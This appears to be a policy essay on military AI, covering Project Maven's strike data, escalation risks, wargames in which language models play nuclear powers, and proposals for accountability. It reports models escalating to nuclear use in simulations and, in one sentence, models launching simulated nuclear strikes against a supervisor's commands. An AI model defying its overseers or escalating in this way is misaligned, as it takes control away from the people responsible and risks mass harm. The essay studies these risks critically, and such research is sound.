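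This record is an imperfect guide to AI. Maven finds targets for crewed aircraft as well as for drones, so it doesn't always remove soldiers from danger. Early judgements about a weapon can also quickly become outdated. In War on the Rocks, Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann expected the drones of the time to have little effect on relations between states, because air defences could shoot them down. By 2025, Ukraine was planning to make as many as four million drones in a year.

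### More targets in a day

Target-finding software could increase deaths even if it causes no additional wars and makes every strike more accurate. The numbers in the following example are invented, and a wrongful strike is one that hits people or buildings the army should not have attacked.

| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that are wrongful | 10% | 4% |
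| Wrongful strikes | 100 | 200 |
| Other strikes | 900 | 4,800 |

Each strike is now less than half as likely to be wrongful, but the army carries out five times as many, so the number of wrongful strikes doubles. To keep that number at 100, the army would have to reduce the error rate to 2% or stop at 2,500 strikes.

Someone who judged the system one strike at a time would prefer it every time and never notice the total harm. Economists call a similar pattern the rebound effect. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power cheap enough to use for more things.

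The example assumes that AI leads to more strikes, without showing it. It also leaves out what the additional strikes achieve. They might save lives overall by shortening the war or replacing heavier bombardment. If they achieve nothing, the harm is greater than the table shows, because the 3,900 additional strikes have also killed people or destroyed things that the army was allowed to attack.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) offers a rough comparison of alleged American strikes in Somalia before and after the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars documented 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after (Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026).

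At the old rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher death rate per strike accounts for the rest. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five. So the accuracy gain in the invented example did not appear in Somalia.

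But Maven may not have caused either increase. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened Obama's near-certainty rule for protecting civilians. Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes. Since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, outsiders cannot separate these causes. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes more cautiously that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. *Bot Mutiny*, citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the first Maven models were crude and detected less than 30% of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions.

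In the war with Iran, the United States hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count that Klare cites. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all the American strikes. Airwars found that the United States and Israel reported hitting more targets in the first 100 hours than the coalition against Islamic State did in its first six months.

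It is unclear how much of this was due to AI. Admiral Cooper described the opening assault as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The United States had nothing like Maven in 2003, so his comparison is hard to reconcile with CSIS's estimate that Maven made ten times as many strikes possible, unless the two measure different things.

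The pace also dropped. American forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day over the 38 days, roughly a third of the number on the first day. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* points out that aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original target list was probably running out too, and staff take time to identify and check new targets. Better software would speed up that work but would not provide more aircraft or rested crews.

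The large number of strikes did not bring a quick victory. In late November, nearly nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and that the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A government that defends targeting software by claiming it shortens wars cannot use this war as evidence, though one war cannot prove that faster targeting never shortens a conflict.

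### Less time to decide

Admiral Cooper has said that AI can turn work that took hours or days "into seconds", as RTÉ reported. During a crisis, this speed might force an opponent to hurry too. If one country can find and destroy another's missiles within an hour, the other's leaders have less time to check a warning, call their opponents or wait for better information. They may order an attack for fear of losing the chance. Garcia (2026), a scholar at Northeastern University, fears that leaders of nuclear-armed states could feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening.

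The best historical support is a false alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches. Petrov had only minutes to decide, and a system that recommended an immediate response might have given him less chance to doubt the warning.

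Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. If software examines a radar signal in one minute instead of twenty, the president has nineteen more minutes to think, though faster enemy missiles could reduce that gain. Garcia describes no crisis in which AI escalated a conflict by shortening the time for a decision. Researchers have mostly studied this danger in wargames and simulations.

### Misread signals and interacting machines

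Governments often go to war because they misjudge what an opponent can do or intends to do. AI could add to these errors. It might misclassify a military exercise as preparation for an invasion. If the government relying on it then took precautions, the other side might see them as preparation for an attack.

Armed forces have made fatal errors of this kind with less advanced systems. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. In January 2020, Iran fired missiles in revenge for Soleimani's death. Hours later, an Iranian air-defence unit expecting American retaliation mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Neither error started a war. The first killed allies, and the second was so obviously a mistake that Iran admitted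 it within days.

Two automated systems could also react to each other before anyone understood what was happening. The best-known example comes from financial markets, where trading programs helped to send American share prices plunging and then rebounding within about half an hour on 6 May 2010. An automatic five-second pause on one exchange helped to stop the fall. Countries in a crisis have no higher authority that can pause both sides. However, trading programs act without human approval, while leaders still decide whether to go to war and may have strong reasons to accept a small loss instead.

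The historian Geoffrey Blainey doubted in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars ever begin by accident, since leaders usually choose to fight even when they misjudge the consequences. If he is right, accidents between machines matter mainly because they could give leaders a reason or pretext for war. They would be most dangerous between governments that already expected to fight.

AI could also reduce misjudgements. Some scholars Lin-Greenberg discusses propose "deterrence by detection", in which drones reveal that a country is massing troops, so its neighbour can prepare and the attacker loses the advantage of surprise. This is plausible, but it failed in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine even though American intelligence agencies had detected its build-up and the government had publicised it for months. Good intelligence can correct an attacker's belief that it is unobserved, but it won't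 stop an attacker that expects to win even without surprise.

### Arms races

When a country buys target-finding software because its neighbour has it, the neighbour may feel threatened in turn. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each government becomes less safe by trying to become safer.

AI could make the dilemma worse. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show what a rival's software can do. Garcia argues that secrecy about military AI leads each side to assume the worst. Competition could also tempt armies to use systems before testing them properly, which would make misread signals more likely.

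Governments are competing over military AI. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute, cites the January 2026 US strategy to create "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" and China's display of four-legged robots that can fire weapons. According to Owuamanam (2026), the UN General Assembly warned of an arms race and of lower thresholds for using force in its most recent resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution passed by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025. The vote shows that many governments are worried, but it is not evidence that their fears are justified.

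Researchers have long disagreed about whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. In 1983 Paul Diehl measured military build-ups differently and found a much weaker connection. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governments arm when they already expect a war. The United States and the Soviet Union had an arms race for four decades without fighting each other directly, though they armed opposing sides in many wars.

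A government can also use talk of an AI race to justify decisions it would otherwise have to defend. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, who edited a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal* on military AI, ask whether the race is as inevitable as people often say and, if so, what it would permit Australia to do. A rival's purchase of an AI system may be a good reason to improve defences against it, but does not necessarily justify buying the same system.

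### Deterrence

Supporters of military AI answer that it deters attacks. Bot Mutiny reports that when journalists asked Palantir about the deaths in Somalia, the company called Maven "critical to both deterrence, the avoidance of wars", and the protection of civilians if a war comes.

The political scientist Amy Zegart makes a more specific version of the argument, based partly on a survey of 259 military officers. Earlier theorists held that a threat is more believable if making it is costly. Zegart argues that drones make threats believable because they are cheap enough that a country could keep fighting for years. The advantage is greatest against opponents without drones, according to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, so it should shrink as more countries and armed groups acquire them.

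Some evidence from real wars suggests that drones can force an opponent to change course. *The drone revolution?* describes Yemen's Houthi rebels as an early case of successful coercion against a state that had intervened in their war. But a weapon that helps rebels coerce a state may also encourage other rebels to start wars, because its low cost makes it easier to start fighting as well as making threats to continue more believable.

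Deterrence is hard to test because an attack that never happened leaves little evidence of why. A system's effect also depends on whether it strengthens a country's defences or threatens its neighbour's missiles. Armed forces can use Maven for both, so Palantir's general statement does not establish whether the software makes an attack more or less likely.

### Firms that profit from use

In a Carnegie Council podcast, Schwarz argues that the way investors finance military technology creates pressure to use it. Venture capital funds expect most of the many young companies they invest in to fail, and rely on perhaps one in ten to grow fast enough to pay for the rest. A military start-up therefore needs to sell a lot soon, and it can improve its product fastest by testing it in a real war. Schwarz mentions a fund that runs boot camps to bring start-ups' technology to the Ukrainian front. These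 companies also lobby governments, hire former officials and place their own people in government jobs.

Battlefield testing makes this argument stronger for AI companies than for traditional arms dealers. A company that sells tanks can make money from a country that never uses them, and many did so during the Cold War. An AI company also gains data when its software is used in combat, which it can use to improve the software and win the next contract.

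But companies do not declare wars, and Ukraine would need drones even if nobody profited from them. A single company's restraint may not change much either. The demand for Project Maven came from the Pentagon, and Shabibi recounts that when Google left the project in 2018 after protests about its involvement, Palantir took its place.

In the 1930s, a US Senate committee under Gerald Nye investigated a similar suspicion, that arms makers and bankers had drawn the country into the First World War. It found bribery and enormous profits, but little proof that these had caused American entry into the war. The evidence on AI companies is at about the same stage. Schwarz has identified a financial motive and ways for companies to act on it. Showing that the companies had made a war more likely or longer would require evidence such as records of a supplier urging a government to begin or continue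 a particular campaign.

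## What wargames and simulations show about escalation

Governments keep most records of their crises secret, and nobody can rerun a war to see how it would have gone without AI. Researchers therefore invent crises and watch how players respond. The players may be military officers or language models acting for countries. In some games they can propose any action, while in others they choose from a fixed list.

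Researchers then rank the actions by how escalatory they are, with a military strike above a show of force and a show of force above a diplomatic protest. Some also give each action points so that they can average the results of many games. To find out what causes escalation, researchers have to run the same crisis several times and change one thing. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games in which the organisers varied how much experienced security professionals knew about a rival's use of AI.

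### Human players

Lin-Greenberg used this method in his experiments on the loss of drones. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each of which played a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for its commander.

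All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike. None of the four drone teams did, preferring measures such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations or sending fighter jets to escort the next drone. In their discussions, all three teams that had lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's forces and two wanted to punish it, but no drone team expressed either wish.

Seven teams are too few for much statistical analysis, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If three of the seven would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, a random draw would have given the crewed aircraft to exactly those three only one time in 35. A more serious limit is that nobody played Katunia, so the games measured only one response and could not show whether restraint would have ended the crisis or invited another attack. The games were also about the risk to soldiers, not about AI.

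*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation, about a conflict in which armed forces used AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give the systems, and some used that choice to demonstrate resolve. Automating a response can strengthen a threat because the opponent cannot hope that someone will hesitate to carry it out, but it also makes a mistaken response harder to stop. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

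RAND also concluded that crewed forces may be better than uncrewed ones for deterrence. This fits Lin-Greenberg's result, since a country that would hardly react to losing a drone shows little commitment by sending one. The finding about speed comes from a single exploratory game, with no comparison game in which people controlled everything. It illustrates how the speed of machines could escalate a conflict, but it can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

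### Language models in charge of countries

Researchers can run far more games with language models than with officers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the game that several later studies adapted. Eight invented countries interacted for 14 simulated days, and in each run a single language model made the decisions for all of them. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and started the game from a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

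Actions scored from −2, for steps such as opening peace negotiations, to 60, for a nuclear attack. A country could therefore make 29 peace offers, launch one nuclear strike and finish with a total of 2. The researchers had to choose some weights, but an average based on them can hide the difference between many small provocations and one catastrophe.

All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the 14 days. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, though most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers, which suggests that such training helps limit escalation.

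In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could make a model less aggressive. They repeated the calm version of the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They either lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, or added about 50 words to its instructions, and ran the game ten times for each change.

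| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh its aims against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The model chose about six nuclear actions in ten runs with no changes, and none with the de-escalation instruction. Tension still grew during the game, but more slowly, and the score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

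Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They show that careful users can make at least this one model less aggressive with little effort. But they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so they have not shown that the model's advice improved. A model that proposed disarmament every day would have scored very well. And if 50 words can cut the score by more than half, another 50 from an impatient officer might raise it. Users also cannot count on a model to obey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.

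### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

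| Share of its games in which the model reached | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear use or higher (450+) | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| A threat to destroy cities or higher (850+) | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 14% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. To imitate accidents, Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one, and this twice turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing, although the models sometimes reduced their violence. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

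Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to escalate and to win. In open-ended games, it reached the level of limited nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always reached that level and won three-quarters of the time. But those games also had different storylines, so, as Payne acknowledges, the effect of the deadline is hard to isolate.

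The rules favoured aggression. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was wider, so conceding tended to lose territory. A side could even win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, because the game counted the result as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn. Some of the briefings also encouraged aggression. In the scenario in which Gemini chose all-out war, Payne had told both leaders that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. A real president could ask how reliable that intelligence was.

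The top figures in the table may also overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because the scoring ranks a threat to destroy cities above an actual nuclear strike on troops. A model that threatened cities but fired nothing would still count as having reached limited nuclear use.

The rules cannot explain everything, though, because the three models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis about loyalty to allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

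### How far the answer depends on the question

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses separate multiple-choice questions instead of a long game. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that builds planning software for the US military. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, advised a named country. In the escalation scenarios, they could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each model answered every version of every question five times, which produced 380,560 responses.

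Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the escalation answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all of these recommended threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

These rates look much lower than Payne's, but a model has many chances to escalate during a game. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. A low rate per question is therefore less reassuring if a model advises throughout a long crisis.

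The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officers who asked the same question could receive very different advice. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by at most about eight percentage points.

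The list of options also had some influence on the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across the sample, they mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, as a human adviser might.

The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In one scenario, the country was already winning comfortably and had no need to launch, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. The English figure rose to 93% when Touchent added an explicit instruction to reason in English, and was 37% when the instruction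 was to reason in Japanese instead.

Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game in which launching guaranteed a win, so the experiment is better evidence of sensitivity to wording than of a wish to start a nuclear war.

All three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games, and recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. No single number describes how likely this model is to escalate, so a ministry that wanted to know would have to test it on the tasks its own staff would set, with the instructions and documents they would give it.

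### Whether law-abiding models escalate less

If models that respect the law also kept wars small, a government could learn from a legal test much of what it needed to know about escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) offers some evidence on whether they do. Drinkall adapted the game of Rivera and colleagues to record what the models attacked, and ran it 30 times with each of three models. Six countries each took three actions a turn for 14 turns. Of the 30 available actions, 15 were strikes, with five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

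Drinkall also estimated the civilian casualties from each type of civilian or dual-use strike, using real attacks from the past ten years.

| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 17% | About a third | 67% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 14.8 | 16.8 | 17.4 |
| Expected civilian casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
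| Expected civilian casualties per strike, turns 10–14 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 37.4 |

All three models sometimes attacked civilians, a serious failing in anything meant to advise a commander, but they did not do so indiscriminately. Each run involved 252 choices (six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns), and a program that picked at random would have hit civilian targets about 42 times. Drinkall accepts that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged aggression.

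Obedience to the law and restraint went together only partly. Llama attacked civilians most often and caused the most expected harm per strike, while Gemini attacked them least often. But Gemini's expected harm per strike rose by 87% between the early and late turns, the largest proportional increase of the three models. The models also hardly differed in their dual-use strikes, some of which could be lawful.

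The two measures also overlap, because a strike on a hospital counts as an attack on civilians and raises the average harm. Neither measure covers strikes on military targets, to which Drinkall assigned no casualties, so a model could turn a border incident into a major war by bombing every enemy airbase and still have a perfect legal score.

GPT-5.2 came close to this in one of Payne's games. As defeat approached, it chose several nuclear strikes and described them as "strictly limited to military targets". It is doubtful that such strikes could be lawful, but the model had evidently adopted a rule about targets and still escalated. To find out how often legal compliance and escalation occur together, researchers would need to score the same runs for both, and to count attacks on soldiers as well as on civilians.

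### Playing a president and advising a staff

Payne, Drinkall, and Jensen and colleagues did not test human players on their scenarios, so their results cannot show whether people would have been more careful. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That is a reason for concern, but even experts may behave differently in a game, and Lin-Greenberg warns that players may take more risks when nobody can die.

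The larger problem is that in most of these studies, including the games of Rivera and colleagues, Drinkall and Payne, the model ran a country and its decisions took effect at once. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Elbaum and Panter imagine a more likely use, in which a staff officer at the US military's European Command gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Either the officer or the commander can reject a reckless suggestion.

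This should make a model's aggression less dangerous, but staff who tend to follow a machine's advice, or who see only the options it has kept, would provide little protection. Jensen and colleagues also worry that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal.

Lin-Greenberg's method would suit this question well. Researchers could put several teams of officers through the same crisis, give a language model to a randomly chosen half of the teams, and compare the plans the teams send to their commander.

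## What taking responsibility would require in practice

A defence ministry could run an experiment like that before buying the model, when refusing would still be easy. It is not currently required to, because an Article 36 review covers only legality. A government that accepted responsibility for making wars more likely or more violent would have to act on that responsibility when it buys a system, when it considers going to war, when its officers choose targets, and after they have killed civilians.

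### An escalation assessment before the purchase

An escalation assessment would accompany the legal review and forecast what the system would lead people to do. For a target-finding tool, it would estimate how many more strikes a day the army could carry out and how many civilians those strikes would probably kill. It would also cover how the most likely enemy would respond and how much time that enemy's leaders would have to think in a crisis.

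*AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) collects proposals from a research project, several of which would fit into such a document. The engineers Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams want trained experts to assess the risks of any AI tool that informs a decision to go to war, and to specify in advance which later changes would require a new assessment. Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear strategy, would include early-warning software and precise conventional missiles, even those of allies without nuclear weapons, because these can upset nuclear deterrence too. The lawyer Ashley Deeks suggests that close allies test their AI systems against each other, which might reveal dangerous interactions before the systems meet a real enemy's.

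The office that wants the system should not write the assessment. Assaad and Williams suggest an independent regulator, perhaps modelled on those for nuclear technology, to make sure experts assess the risks properly. It could commission the assessment from planners, intelligence analysts and specialists on the rival country, publish a summary, and give the secret parts to a parliamentary committee with the necessary clearance.

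The government should also decide in advance what finding would stop a purchase, since a ministry that has already chosen a supplier can explain away almost any forecast. It could refuse to buy a system that mainly helps whichever side strikes first. It could also refuse an advisory model if, in trials, teams of its own officers recommended force clearly more often with the model than without it. A minister could overrule such a finding, but would have to give parliament the reasons in writing.

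All this would take months and might reveal to rivals what the government was worried about. A country under attack could not wait, so it would need permission to buy first and assess soon after. The forecasts would often be wrong. But a government that buys a weapon to deter a rival is already relying on a forecast of how the rival will respond, usually one that nobody outside the ministry has examined.

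No government has adopted exactly this procedure, but the United States once had a similar one. In 1975 Congress began to require "arms control impact statements" for major weapons programmes. Officials wrote them about programmes the government already wanted to fund, and the first were so brief that members of Congress complained. Congress dropped the requirement in the 1990s. Escalation assessments could also become a formality, with officials writing that every new system "strengthens deterrence".

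Recent American contracts set a narrower condition. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026).

### Oversight bodies and proxy responsibility

Suppose a cabinet receives an AI forecast that a neighbouring country will probably attack within days. The cabinet strikes first, and the forecast turns out to be wrong. The software cannot be held accountable for the error, and so many people built, installed and used it that no one person seems responsible.

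The political scientist Mitja Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, proposes that somebody accept responsibility for the AI system in advance. "Proxy responsibility" means taking responsibility for the decisions of someone or something that cannot bear it, as a guardian might for a small child. To make this possible, Sienknecht would create an AI oversight body to advise those who decide on the use of force. Its members would include experts in law, ethics and technology, people from civil society, developers, decision-makers and "integrators", who fit an AI system into an organisation's work and whom outsiders tend to forget. The body would be part of the military but have strong links to politics, the law and business.

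The oversight body might examine the forecasting system in peacetime, find out which kinds of troop movement it misreads, and tell the cabinet during the crisis how far to trust it. If the body's members had approved a system they should have known was unreliable, they could fairly be blamed.

However, a body that only gives advice may have too little power to deserve much responsibility. If ministers can ignore it, its members could be like an officer who must sign for a weapon without being able to test it. Giving it a veto over war would be worse, because voters could not remove its members. As a compromise, the body could forbid ministers to rely on a particular AI system but leave them free to decide based on other evidence.

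Leaders might also use the body Sienknecht proposes to avoid responsibility. Erskine insists that AI advice neither shifts nor reduces the responsibility of political and military leaders and legislatures for going to war. She fears that leaders will treat the software as if it could be responsible in their place, and that a confident prediction will make a doubtful war seem permissible. Sienknecht's proposal is compatible with Erskine's view only if the body is responsible for the quality of the AI advice and the leaders remain responsible for the war.

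Checking also takes time. The researcher Osonde Osoba, who favours rules for responsible AI, describes a hypothetical case in which a slow process gives a country less time to respond to a threat and so weakens its deterrence. This is a good reason to do most of the checking before a crisis, but a weaker reason to skip it, since a false alarm can also start a war.

The main difficulty would be staffing, because few experts understand both machine learning and military intelligence, and fewer still have security clearances. No state has announced a body like Sienknecht's. Australia's inspector-general of intelligence has noted that many agencies are organising AI governance boards. These are a modest start, but they could gradually lose their influence. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis warn that an institution can build deference to machines into its procedures, for instance by shortening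 the time for checks because the software is usually right.

### Names, pace, refusals and records in targeting

Australia has gone further than most countries in naming the people responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the country's 2025 defence policy, which requires every military use of AI to have a known "Accountable Officer" who answers for what the system does and what results. Nobody may pass that duty on to the technology. The policy looks easy to carry out, but the officer needs time and technical help to do the job. The policy becomes a formality if one officer answers for dozens of systems or takes over a system that a predecessor chose. It also lets the officer choose how humans will control the system, so someone else should check that choice.

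Limiting the pace of strikes would protect time for review. The delay could let some targets escape, but a large military could review fixed targets quickly by assigning more reviewers. The United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 officers, and they could have started weeks earlier. A mobile rocket launcher, however, may fire at a town and drive away within half an hour. An army could therefore set a shorter minimum review time for moving targets and no minimum for incoming missiles.

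No major military has announced such a limit, and armies would have to find out how much time people need. In Erskine's report, Neil Renic proposes finding this out in virtual reality, by speeding up decisions until people can no longer reason about them or override the software. A commander could still evade the limit by classifying most targets as urgent, or by making officers wait thirty minutes without giving them anything new to examine.

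Officers also need to be able to refuse. American policy calls for humans to oversee military AI, but *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's rules for buying software include no fixed check, before development begins in earnest, that meaningful oversight is technically possible. A program manager could follow those rules and still deliver a targeting tool with no practical way to override it.

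*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) uses the term "symbolic safeguards" for checks that make a system look legitimate without constraining it. Its examples include the reported twenty-second reviews of Lavender's targets. An army could detect such safeguards with a method used in airports, where software sometimes adds a fake weapon to an X-ray image to see whether the screener notices. In exercises, trainers could put schools and clinics on the target list and count how many the officers reject. If the officers approve nearly all of them, their authority to refuse does very little to constrain the system.

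Taking responsibility would also require detailed records. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) acknowledges that the infrastructure for reconstructing an AI system's behaviour makes the system more expensive and takes significant work, but argues that a military tribunal could not do its job without it. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan wants each system's logs to link every stage, from data collection to use in the field, to a person or team with the power to act. He also wants any change to the records to be detectable.

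A perfect log can show that an officer clicked "approve" after nineteen seconds, but not whether the officer thought about the target. And nobody learns anything from logs that the army keeps but never reads.

### Trying the safeguards on past failures

These measures all concern the last few steps before an attack. Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks the debate focuses too much on those steps. In the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), he describes a weapon as part of a system of people, machines, rules and routines, any of which can contribute to a disaster.

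His example is the warship *Vincennes*, whose crew reported that a climbing airliner was descending. The ship's computer displayed the altitude correctly, but not how fast it was changing. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing or diving, the crew had to compare readings themselves during a gun battle. A systems engineer had suggested displaying the rate of change, but the designers did not adopt the idea. The investigators who blamed the crew left out the people who had made that error more likely.

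In his latest article, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), Regan argues that people have distinct obligations at each stage of a weapon's life, from the discussions before development to the review after its use. This makes it easier to find everyone who contributed to an error, but it could leave each of them with a vague share of the blame. An army could reduce that risk by naming a responsible person at every stage and recording each safety suggestion that designers rejected, who rejected it and why.

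Chateigner assessed which safeguards are worth having by asking whether each would have changed the outcome in eight past cases. The test gives the following results for three cases, two of them from 2026.

| Would it have helped? | The *Vincennes*, 1988 | The school in Minab, 2026 | The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person for each part of the system | Perhaps, if someone had answered for the display | Perhaps, if someone had answered for the database | Probably not |
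| A minimum time for review | No, the crew believed an attack was imminent | Perhaps, though unhurried reviews had missed the error | Probably not |
| Authority to refuse | No, the captain already had it | Only if someone had noticed the playground | Not after launch, since nobody could reach the drone |
| Software that draws attention to doubts | Probably | Probably | Probably not |

The last column is discouraging because the attackers apparently meant to hit the petrol station. Most of these safeguards help when an army tries to spare civilians but makes a mistake. They do little to restrain an army that isn't trying, which depends on courts, sanctions and the other side's air defences.

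The test has its own weaknesses. In hindsight it is easy to think of the one check that would have worked. Past failures also do not show how often a safeguard would have delayed a strike that saved lives. And because the test is applied to mistakes, it would not detect a campaign in which every strike was lawful but there were far too many.

### After civilians die

The United States has shown that a military can account for a mistaken strike when it investigates itself seriously. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship looking for a different building destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Within seven months, the military published a redacted version of its investigation and disciplined 16 people. It also paid $6,000 to the family of each person killed and $3,000 to each injured person.

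Kunduz also shows how such measures fall short. The military investigated its own conduct, although Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, had asked for an independent inquiry. Nobody faced criminal charges, and the payments were very small. Even this was more than the families in Minab had received by late November 2026, when the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the school.

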